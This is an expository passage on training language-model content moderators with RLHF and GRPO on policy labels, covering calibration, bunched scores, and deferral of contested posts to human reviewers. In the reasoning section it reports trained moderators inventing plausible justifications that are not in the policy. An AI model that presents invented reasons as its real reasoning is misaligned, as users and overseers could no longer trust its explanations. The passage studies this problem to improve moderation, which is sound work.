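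There seems to be no published test of whether instruction tuning or RLHF makes models more reliable at moderating posts that divide annotators, and the closest comparisons usually measure something else. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) follows a model through instruction tuning and two forms of preference training, and finds no significant change in the toxicity of the text it writes. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma write less toxic text than their base models. Neither result shows whether the tuned models are better at judging other people's posts.

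The closest evidence on judgement comes from Selvaganapathy and Nasim's *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, which compared how well "censored" models, which had more safety training, and "uncensored" models, which had very little, detected hate speech while adopting political personas. Under a strict measure, the censored models were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. The 2025 version of the study reported 78.7% for the censored models and the same 64.1% for the uncensored ones, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 5 on revision.

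This is some evidence that safety training doesn't generally ruin a model's judgement. It doesn't establish that RLHF improves judgement, because the study compared models as deployed, and these can differ in many ways besides safety training. Overall accuracy also can't show whether the censored models flagged too many harmless posts.

Over-flagging is well documented, for example in the twelve models that Lu and colleagues tested. But without results for the same models before RLHF, we can't tell whether RLHF, instruction tuning, the original training text or the wording of the prompt caused it. The refusals in the OpenAI experiment make RLHF a plausible cause, though a model that tends to refuse requests won't necessarily flag more posts.

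Claims about "RLHF for moderation" need checking against how each model was trained. The PKU-SafeRLHF project produced a moderator with an F1 of 0.93 on the project's own data, compared with 0.87 for Llama Guard 2, but it was trained on safety labels, not through RLHF. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but with stored labels instead of human preferences.

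## Reinforcement learning rewarded for matching policy labels

Reinforcement learning on labels replaces RLHF's reward model with a program that awards 1 if the model's verdict matches the stored label and 0 if it doesn't. A longer or politer explanation, which might raise the reward in RLHF, has no effect on this one.

Instruction tuning can use the same labels, but it trains the model to reproduce a prepared answer, including any reasoning in it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning. Training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a verdict that matches the label, so developers need labels but no written explanations.

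The labels can still be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes errors in the stored answer from errors in the program that checks the model's answer against it. In moderation, the stored answer is the policy label, and checking whether two one-word verdicts match is trivial, so nearly all the risk comes from wrong labels.

### One post and eight verdicts

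Developers of moderator models often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that became popular for training models in mathematics. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

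Suppose the stored label for the wedding post is "violation", and the model gives that verdict in two of eight answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two matching answers each have an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and the other six each have −0.58. The update makes every word of the two matching answers slightly more likely, including the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was good. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain by changing an answer's probability.

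| Answers that match the label, out of eight | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight verdicts on a post are the same, whether right or wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that post.

### Why the reward favours certainty

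Now consider many posts that the model can't tell apart, a share q of which have the label "violation". If the model answers "violation" with probability p, its verdict matches the label with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

This is also the expected reward, which is linear in p. If q is above 0.5, the reward increases with p, so p = 1 is best. When 60% of the labels are "violation", the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is 0.52 for a model that answers "violation" 60% of the time and 0.60 for one that always does. With a 51–49 split, the slope is gentler, but p = 1 is still best.

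Cross-entropy gives a different result because its penalty grows with the model's confidence in the wrong answer. With this reward, a mismatch always earns zero, so the model gains nothing by hedging. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which verdict training favours, because it is the same for two matches out of eight as for six.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model would restrain this. If the starting model gives "violation" probability s and the penalty has weight β, the best p satisfies

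p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × e^((2q − 1)/β).

With a neutral start, a 60–40 split and β = 0.1, the model would answer "violation" 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues set β to zero in all their experiments at Meta because their moderators did better without the penalty. The expected reward is then highest when the model is certain of its answer, although training may stop before it reaches that point.

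#### Rewarding a stated probability

Developers can instead ask the model for a verdict and a confidence, and reward both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a term based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If developers subtract this squared gap from the usual reward, a model that answers "violation" on the 60–40 posts with complete confidence receives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average. With a stated confidence of 0.6, it receives 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

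Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO can undermine such a reward. They trained models to state the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the best answer was the true frequency.

In a simulation with 20 categories of question, standard GRPO taught the model to give the lowest or highest probability available, 0.01 or 0.99. Its average calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without dividing by the standard deviation. A four-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern, with an error of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost identical in both cases, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

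On the 60–40 posts, dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence. Suppose some of the eight answers state a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.9. When the label is "violation", the reward for 0.9 is 0.41 higher than the reward for 0.6. When the label is "no violation", it is 1.39 lower. Over many posts, the reward for 0.9 is lower by an average of 0.31, which correctly favours 0.6. But the division makes the gap between the two rewards the same size under either label. Since 0.9 gets the higher reward 60% of the time, training then favours it.

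Removing the division is a small change, but these experiments did not test it on moderation. It also wouldn't correct the exaggeration that majority voting introduces into the labels.

### Meta's three tasks

Liu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on three moderation tasks from Meta's products (Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3), mainly using open Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They were interested in the method partly because expert labels take a long time to collect. At Meta, policy staff label a few hundred examples and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months.

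The main measure was recall at 90% precision, which is the share of violations a moderator catches when the platform sets the threshold so that 90% of flags are correct. Models trained only with reinforcement learning often matched or beat models instruction-tuned on tens of thousands of examples, despite using just 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3.

Reinforcement learning also improved models that had already been instruction-tuned. It typically added 5 to 15 percentage points when instruction tuning had used a few thousand examples, and less when it had used tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues think that heavy instruction tuning makes a model rely on familiar patterns and limits its ability to try other reasoning.

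On Task 2, a single answer from the instruction-tuned model was right 72% of the time, and at least half of 32 answers were right on 77% of posts. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 82% and 83%. Taking 32 answers instead of one now added one point rather than five, because the model's answers to the same post had become much more alike.

This is the expected result of the straight-line reward. Training makes the model's answers more consistent, which is probably what a platform wants on clear cases. On a contested post, though, a five-to-three split among the model's answers may have been a useful sign of doubt, and training tends to remove it.

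The results depended heavily on the training settings. On Task 1, recall at 90% precision was 0.17 with eight answers per post and 0.65 with 64. In another test, recall rose from 0.18 to 0.85 as the researchers used more data for each update. A platform that tried reinforcement learning with poor settings could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

### What happened to the reasoning

When the reward depended mainly on the label, the model's reasoning shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, because the model could earn the reward without explaining its answers. Some answers were little more than "true" or "false".

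Models trained by reinforcement learning alone also drifted from their instructions. Instruction tuning beforehand prevented this, but the models then justified the stored label with orderly, plausible reasons that had no basis in the policy. Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to measure these faults. Factual errors sometimes seemed to decline during training, but mostly because the answers became shorter and contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

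Invented reasons are a particular danger on borderline posts, where people can reasonably argue for either verdict. Two models trained on different panels' votes might write equally fluent arguments, one for removing the wedding joke and the other for keeping it. A user who appealed the removal would learn little from either argument.

The Meta team responded by adding rewards for the format, length and quality of the reasoning, each weighted the same as the reward for the label. A language model or a person judged quality using a rubric of questions, such as whether the model being trained had compared two profile pictures correctly. These are the results on Task 1, with confidence intervals in brackets.

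| Rewards | F1, Qwen3 8B | F1, Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| With length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| With length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but both models improved by a similar amount. Even the best versions had a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of their flags were wrong. The study reports a much higher F1 of 0.87 for Qwen3 8B in a later experiment on the same task and does not explain the difference, which may be due to training settings.

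Like OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a rubric works best when its questions have clear answers.

Researchers outside Meta have also had to deal with shrinking reasoning. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained models to find hateful memes in English and propaganda memes in Arabic. They penalised very short reasoning to stop the models from leaving it empty, but gave no extra reward for exceeding a minimum length. Adding GRPO to instruction tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.80 on the hateful memes and from 0.54 to 0.60 on the Arabic ones.

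They also tried GRPO on unlabelled memes, using the consensus of the model's own answers as the label. Macro-F1 rose by 1.5 points on the Arabic memes and fell by one point on the hateful memes. This training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, so it could make the model more certain about a contested meme without giving it any new information about what people think.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a moderator for text, images, video and audio whose developers rewarded concise reasoning because models often keep writing after they have reached the right answer. Reasoning may not always justify the extra computation. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), adding GRPO clearly helped a moderator that explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, but had no decisive advantage when the verdict came first.

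### Scores that bunch at the extremes

A platform that sets its own threshold needs scores that differ from post to post. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning models mostly gave "violation" a probability close to 0 or 1. By the time such a model writes its verdict, it has usually stated the conclusion in its reasoning, so the next word is nearly certain. The probability therefore reflects how well the verdict fits that reasoning, not how easily the model could have reasoned its way to the other verdict.

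A threshold is almost useless when scores bunch together. If hundreds of posts all score about 0.99 and only 80% of them are violations, no threshold can separate the flags most likely to be correct from the rest, so the moderator can't reach 90% precision without missing most violations.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to have the model reason about the post several times and average the probabilities. If five answers argued for removing the wedding joke and three for keeping it, the average would be about 0.63 instead of a number near 0 or 1. On Task 2, this raised recall at 90% precision by up to 0.05 compared with a single answer built by always choosing the most likely next word. A single answer with some randomness already gained 0.03, so averaging itself added little, and the benefit levelled off at about four answers.

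Averaging can only recover doubt that still appears in the model's answers. If reinforcement learning has taught the model to argue for removal every time, the average will be near 1 as well.

The other remedy was to change the prompt so that the model gave an initial verdict, answered narrower questions, such as whether the post contained a link, and then gave a final verdict. On Task 3, recall at 90% precision was 0.59 using scores from the final verdict, compared with 0.05 without this reflection. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, rose from 0.77 to 0.89.

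That is a large gain for a change that needs no new labels. Posts with the stored label "violation" received higher scores than before, but this doesn't show that a score of 0.6 means 60% of people would object. Liu and colleagues did not compare the scores with human votes.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of bunching. It describes Iris, a classifier that the company Reflection built for conversations between users and AI assistants. Iris gives a score for each of 14 kinds of harm, without reading a policy or writing any text. On users' requests, its F1 was 88.8%, almost the same as the 88.5% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger reasoning model. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6%.

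DeepSeek is a general model with the policy in its prompt, so training on moderation labels can't explain its bunched scores. Reasoning before the verdict seems to be enough to cause the bunching, and a reward that favours certainty may make it worse.

### Which examples to learn from

Liu and colleagues also tried to use fewer labels by choosing which examples to train on. Before training, they had Qwen3 8B answer each of 677 Task 1 examples six times. They called an example "easy" if all six answers were right and "hard" if all six were wrong. The rest, where the model's own answers were mixed, went into a "disagreement" group. They then trained the model on different subsets.

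| Training set | Area under the precision–recall curve | F1 | Examples, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) | 61 |
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 566 |
| Disagreement and easy | 0.84 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 601 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) | 677 |

The study's 76 hard examples, 61 examples with disagreement and 566 easy examples add up to 703 instead of 677. The other figures would all fit if there were 540 easy examples, so 566 may be a mistake.

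The model learned as much from 61 examples as from all 677. This is probably because, in GRPO, a post produces no advantage when all the model's answers match the label, so it teaches the model nothing about the verdict. A platform could save money on labelling by running the model on unlabelled posts and paying experts to label only those on which its answers vary. However, this was one experiment with one model on one task.

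The evidence for dropping the hard examples is much weaker. Liu and colleagues write that removing them consistently improves performance, and suggest that hard examples may add noise. But training without them gave slightly lower scores on both measures than training on the full set. The difference was so small that the hard examples seem to have had almost no effect, which is also what we would expect from GRPO on posts that the model always gets wrong.

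Some of the hard examples could well be borderline. A model might get a post wrong six times because the label is a mistake, the post depends on missing context, or the model fails to apply an exception in the policy. People might also disagree about the post, with the label reflecting one view and the model's answer another.

In the earlier invented example, the model gave the wedding joke a 4% probability of violation, so it would call the joke acceptable in all six answers about 78% of the time. When it did, the filter would discard the joke as hard if the experts had labelled it a violation, but keep it as easy if they had labelled it acceptable. The remaining data would overstate how much people agree with each other, always in favour of the model's judgment.

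Liu and colleagues do not break down their results by human agreement, so nobody can check how many of the hard examples were split-vote posts. Their method also can't find such posts reliably, given that a general model's uncertainty only weakly tracked human disagreement in Yadav's data.

#### Seeking out the hard cases

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that most of the benefit of GRPO comes from examples the starting model gets right less than 25% of the time. The model still gets some of these right occasionally, and those are very useful to GRPO because when only one answer in eight matches the label, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Meta's experiment, where the model never succeeded on the hard examples.

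In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou describe a model that checks short video advertisements for violations such as exaggerated claims about income. Many of these violations depend on a mismatch between what the video shows and what the speaker promises. The team collected examples that the model had failed in all four attempts.

The rewards give the model more to learn from when it fails. An answer earns half a point for identifying the general kind of risk and another half for the exact violation, so a partly correct answer can score above the average for answers to the same advertisement. A second language model also scores the reasoning. If all the answers to an advertisement still earn the same reward, the training program skips that advertisement.

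| Training | Both risk and violation type correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on 5,000 examples | 78.3% | 0.867 |
| With rewards for matching labels | 80.1% | 0.894 |
| With scores for reasoning as well | 91.4% | 0.969 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the reasoning, and rewards for matching labels added less than two points of accuracy. Meta also saw the gains from label rewards level off early. But the model that scored the reasoning had access to the correct label, so it might also have rewarded arguments constructed to reach that label. Liu and colleagues had found this fault in their own models.

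Yang and colleagues did not train a version without hard examples, so the study doesn't show whether those examples helped. They also don't break down results by how much human raters agreed. The closest breakdown is by severity. BLM-Guard was 97.8% accurate on high-risk advertisements, 94.0% on medium-risk ones and 90.2% on low-risk ones. A low-risk violation can still be obvious, so these figures are only a loose guide to accuracy on borderline cases.

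### Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard

Meta trained moderators for particular tasks, but OpenAI wanted one that could apply any policy given in its prompt. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal system, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by reinforcement learning to match human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks.

The company often starts with strict policies when it launches a product and relaxes them as it learns about the risks. In some areas, such as self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they select. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches.

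The gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, use the same approach and can be downloaded. OpenAI gives few details of their training, such as how many labels it used or how often the experts agreed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and the gpt-oss models they started from.

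| Model | Correct on every policy | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Strict scoring helps explain the low figures in the first column. Each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would be about 93%. OpenAI doesn't state how many there were.

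The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model beat GPT-5 by 3.1 percentage points on this test, but GPT-5 was ahead on ToxicChat. OpenAI gives no sample size or margin of error for this test, so the safeguard model's lead could be partly due to chance. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is more informative about training because the two models have the same origin. The additional training raised the score by almost 14 points, which is good evidence that training on policy labels helps a model apply several policies together, but not that it helps on posts where experts disagree.

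OpenAI did not train the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard directly, because it wanted developers to see how the model reaches a verdict. It warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. If a developer uses GRPO, training still changes the reasoning even when the reward ignores it, because every word of a successful answer becomes more likely, including the reasoning.

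Both gpt-oss-safeguard models struggled with complicated policies in an outside test, *SafePyramid* (2026), which uses custom policies of increasing difficulty. Their scores fell sharply at the harder levels, but they did much better when the researchers selected the relevant part of the policy in advance.

#### When a trained classifier is better

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. The Iris results support this. Ovalle and colleagues trained their classifier on about 60,000 labelled records, plus about 107,000 with probabilities from a larger model as soft labels. On their own test, they report that it scored more than ten F1 points higher than both gpt-oss-safeguard models and used less than half the computing.

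The test favoured Iris, which had learned the company's policy from thousands of examples, while gpt-oss-safeguard was given only the policy's text. On public test sets, after the team removed items whose labels conflicted with the company's policy, the best general reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris on average.

A group of language models also supplied the 60,000 labels. In a check, their labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The soft labels came from a model, so they reflect that model's uncertainty rather than how people voted. Iris may therefore give a platform scores that work well with a threshold without being any better at recognising when people disagree.

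These findings are consistent with Meta's claim that a few hundred examples can be enough. Reinforcement learning can produce a useful moderator quickly when expert labels are scarce or the policy keeps changing. If the policy is stable and a platform can afford many labels, a classifier may be cheaper to run and easier to adjust.

Mistral's Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter model from 2026, follows a policy in its prompt, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. It caught 65.7% of harmful responses from AI assistants when it could flag at most 5% of safe ones. This was the second-best result, behind Iris at 93.2%.

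OpenAI does not appear to have released a direct successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. In September 2026, it announced the Decisions API, in which a small model called Luna chooses from a fixed list of answers and returns its choice with a confidence level. *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives a response time of about 150 milliseconds. It lists moderation among the uses, with "allow", "limit" and "human review" as possible answers, but includes no test of whether the confidence level matches how often the choice is right.

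## Whether the model can tell which cases are contested

Errors on contested posts would matter less if a platform could identify those posts in advance and send them to human reviewers. The model's confidence is the obvious way to identify them, but a confidence score can predict either whether a verdict will match the reference label or how many people would agree with the verdict.

### Being right and being disputed

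Suppose again that 60% of people would call the wedding joke a violation. The correct confidence in "violation" depends on what the score has to predict.

| What the score predicts | Correct value |
|---|---|
| The answer of one randomly chosen person | 0.60 |
| The majority label of a five-person panel | 0.68 |
| The majority view of the whole population | 1.00 |

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities, using a 60–40 split as an example. If 60% of the population considers each post in a set a violation, a model that is certain of "violation" on every post is perfectly calibrated against the majority view, but its score doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

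Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model's scores can identify contested cases. If 10% of posts break the policy, a model that gives every post a probability of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

### Calibration before and after RLHF

The best-known evidence that RLHF harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an answer on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often that answer was right. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was much worse. The models before and after post-training did equally well on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, so accuracy scores would not have shown the loss of calibration.

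That comparison doesn't separate RLHF from the rest of post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, come closer by comparing a base model, an instruction-tuned version of it, and a version that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. They drew 50 answers to each question and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and worse than the other two.

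They attribute this to the loss function, since cross-entropy penalises overconfidence but preference training and rewards for correct answers do not necessarily do so. This explanation agrees with the earlier calculations for the 60–40 post.

*BaseCal* (2026) and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), however, both report that instruction tuning harms calibration, as RLHF does. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the RLHF-trained chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive to rewording than its base model.

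These experiments mostly used trivia, mathematics and exam questions, which have correct answers. They make it likely that a moderator's confidence is a less reliable guide to its errors after RLHF, but they don't show that a base model could identify which jokes people disagree about.

A platform can partly correct the model's scores afterwards by fitting a curve that converts them into observed frequencies. When Yadav did this on a random sample of comments, the average gap between the model's scores and the share of raters who saw toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.13. But if the wedding joke and a soup recipe both score 0.04, they will still have the same score after the correction.

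### Asking for the vote share

A developer can also ask a model directly how people would vote. In the revised version of their study, Ni and colleagues tested this in 60 setups, which combined five model sizes (from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters), three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining a vote share. Either the model gave a percentage, or it chose a label ten times and the researchers counted its answers.

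The five datasets covered hate speech on the social network Gab (the Gab Hate Corpus), preferences between chatbot replies, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online comments. The prompts included the annotators' guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

Let p be the share of annotators who gave a post the positive label, such as "hate speech", and p̂ the model's prediction of that share. The study uses two measures:

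VarCorr = correlation, across posts, between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂)

DistAlign = average, across posts, of |p − p̂|

The quantity p(1 − p) is highest when people split evenly and zero when they all agree, so VarCorr measures whether the model predicts more disagreement on posts where people disagreed more. It ignores which side the majority took, so a prediction of 0.8 counts as perfect when the true share is 0.2. DistAlign records that error as a gap of 0.6. A higher VarCorr is better, as is a lower DistAlign.

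For each dataset, the researchers used 1,000 random posts and 200 contested ones. On the contested posts, at least two annotators had dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes.

#### Reasoning models against RLHF models

The study mainly compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which it classes as trained with verifiable rewards, with RLHF models built on the same base models. On contested posts, the reasoning models came closer to the human vote than the RLHF models did in 18% of 50 comparisons. On random posts, the reasoning models were ahead in 62% of comparisons on DistAlign and 40% on VarCorr.

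Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Asking the RLHF models to think step by step improved their predictions on contested posts in 70% of comparisons, and forcing the reasoning models to think for longer made little difference.

The researchers also read the answers to 40 posts on which the largest reasoning model and its RLHF counterpart gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's answers focused on the guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model's answers discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. The first approach may well suit a platform that needs a verdict, but it predicts the vote poorly.

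Win rates don't show how large the differences were. These are the results on the Gab Hate Corpus, averaged over the five model sizes, for prompts without examples. The last two models are small text models that the researchers trained on 2,000 posts with at least four votes each.

| Model | VarCorr, random posts | DistAlign, random posts | DistAlign, contested posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.362 | 0.229 | 0.233 |
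| RLHF, step by step | 0.363 | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| Reasoning models | 0.374 | 0.177 | 0.222 |
| ModernBERT, trained on votes | 0.426 | 0.141 | 0.246 |
| DeBERTa, trained on votes | 0.554 | 0.115 | 0.256 |

On contested hate speech, the reasoning models did slightly better than the RLHF models that answered directly and slightly worse than those that worked step by step. None of these scores is good. The minority share on contested posts was always between a third and a half, so a program that answered "50%" every time would have a gap of at most 0.167, smaller than any in the last column.

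The small models did much better than the average language model on random Gab posts. They also beat the best language models on most of the emotion tests and on contested chatbot preferences. But they did worst on contested hate speech, perhaps because most of their training posts drew few votes for "hate speech" and they learned to predict low shares of such votes. Repeated human labels are valuable, but a platform would probably need many of them, especially on contested posts.

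In 98% of comparisons on contested posts, models estimated the split in people's judgments more accurately by stating a percentage than by answering ten times and having the answers counted. This is a reason not to treat agreement between repeated runs as agreement between people. Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of settings, but improved on contested posts in only 57%. Newer and larger models may therefore get better at choosing the majority label without getting much better at estimating how many people agree with it.

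The study compares RLHF with another kind of training, so it can't show that RLHF helps a model predict disagreement. The label "trained with verifiable rewards" is also imprecise, because only the largest reasoning model was trained that way. The four smaller ones learned by imitating its answers.

### Signs of disagreement in ordinary answers

Some models' uncertainty may indicate disagreement among annotators even when the models aren't asked about it directly. Lai and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on four moderation datasets, and all four models were less certain when annotators disagreed more. This tempers Yadav's finding that one commercial model's confidence had almost no relation to disagreement. However, when the models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones.

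Yadav also asked the commercial model whether each comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. He then used the average uncertainty of those six answers to predict which comments were in the quarter with the most disagreement. This gave a ROC AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the confidence of the main answer and 0.50 for guessing.

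The choice of questions mattered. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person did barely better than guessing. The original six questions also failed on hate-speech data from a different platform, scoring 0.52. A developer would therefore need some posts with several human votes each to check that the chosen questions work.

### Training confidence to match the votes

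The confidence score can itself be a training target. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a verdict, a rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. They begin with instruction tuning, where a unanimous post counts three times as much towards learning the verdict as a post that split annotators 3–2. The rationale should mention why people might disagree, so for that part the 3–2 post counts five times as much as the unanimous one.

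They then apply GRPO with a reward for matching the vote share and another for the quality of the rationale. If 60% of people call the wedding joke a violation, an answer of "violation" with confidence 0.95 is off by 0.35 and gets a confidence reward of 0.65. "No violation" with confidence 0.55 implies that 45% would call it a violation, so it is off by 0.15 and gets 0.85. A reward for matching the majority label would be higher for the first answer.

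The researchers tested the method on sarcasm, sentiment and the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected. These are the results on the tweets for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | Average gap from vote share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 |
| Instruction tuning on majority labels | 81.7% | 0.196 |
| The same, then GRPO on majority labels | 83.1% | 0.202 |
| Instruction tuning on labels, rationales and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 |
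| Full method | 83.6% | 0.160 |

GRPO on majority labels made the model more accurate, but its confidence matched the votes slightly less closely, as expected from the derivation for label rewards. The study reports exactly the same gap between confidence and votes for a Llama model in that row, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The full method had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap.

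This is encouraging, but the gap from the vote share also shrinks whenever a model picks the more popular side, so it doesn't isolate the ability to recognise contested tweets. The ability also transferred poorly. After training on sarcasm alone, the model had a gap of 0.228 on the tweets, and its predictions correlated less with the votes than before any training (0.53 against 0.58). A platform should expect to collect several votes per post on its own content.

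The rationales should also be treated with some caution, because GPT-4o wrote the examples after seeing the majority label and the vote split. The model may have learned from them to produce plausible reasons for a known result.

### What deferral can save

Suppose a model moderates 1,000 posts. It is wrong on 5% of the 800 clear posts and 40% of the 200 contested ones, for a total of 40 + 80 = 120 errors. The platform has enough reviewers to check 200 posts.

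| Posts sent to reviewers | Errors among the posts the model decides |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| 200 chosen at random | 96 |
| 100 contested and 100 clear | 75 |
| All 200 contested posts | 40 |

Random deferral leaves the model with 640 clear posts and 160 contested ones, on which it makes 32 + 64 = 96 errors. Deferring exactly the contested posts leaves only the 40 errors on clear posts. Sending a contested post to a reviewer removes 0.40 expected errors, compared with 0.05 for a clear post, so even a signal that finds half the contested posts is useful.

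The table counts only the model's errors, but reviewers will also disagree about contested posts. If people split 60–40 on each of the 200, a single reviewer will depart from the majority view on about 80 of them. Adding the 40 errors on clear posts brings the total back to 120, so by this measure the 200 reviews achieve nothing. Panels of five would reduce the total to about 103 errors but require 1,000 individual judgements, and panels of 25 would reduce it to about 71 but require 5,000.

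Yadav's costs raise a similar objection. With them, review lowers the expected cost only when the probability of a violation is between 0.1 and 0.5. If that probability is the share of people who would call the post a violation, reviewing an evenly split post doesn't lower the expected cost. Review lowers it most when about one person in six would call the post a violation, because either automatic decision then has an expected cost of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for review.

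The best signal for finding disagreement may therefore be a poor one for cutting costs. In Yadav's simulation, deferring the comments with the most uncertain sub-questions was hardly better than deferring at random. Deferring by the main answer's confidence did better, but partly by luck, because a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a vote share of only about 0.24, near the cost threshold of 0.17.

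Deferral is still useful when reviewers have something the model lacks, such as access to the rest of the thread or long training in the policy.

When people would still disagree about a post, Yadav treats escalation as a transfer of authority, because there may be no correct answer to find. Escalation doesn't make the verdict more accurate, but it makes someone answerable for it and lets the platform record the reasons and apply them to the next similar post. Whether this justifies the expense depends on fairness and accountability, which an error count doesn't measure.

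### Deferral tested on moderation data

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested deferral with nine language models on English texts and on short videos in 12 languages. Each model could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a verdict was wrong, using the answer probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" answers.

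Posts marked "inconclusive" for lack of evidence go to senior reviewers, while those that reveal a gap in the policy lead to a change in the rules or more training.

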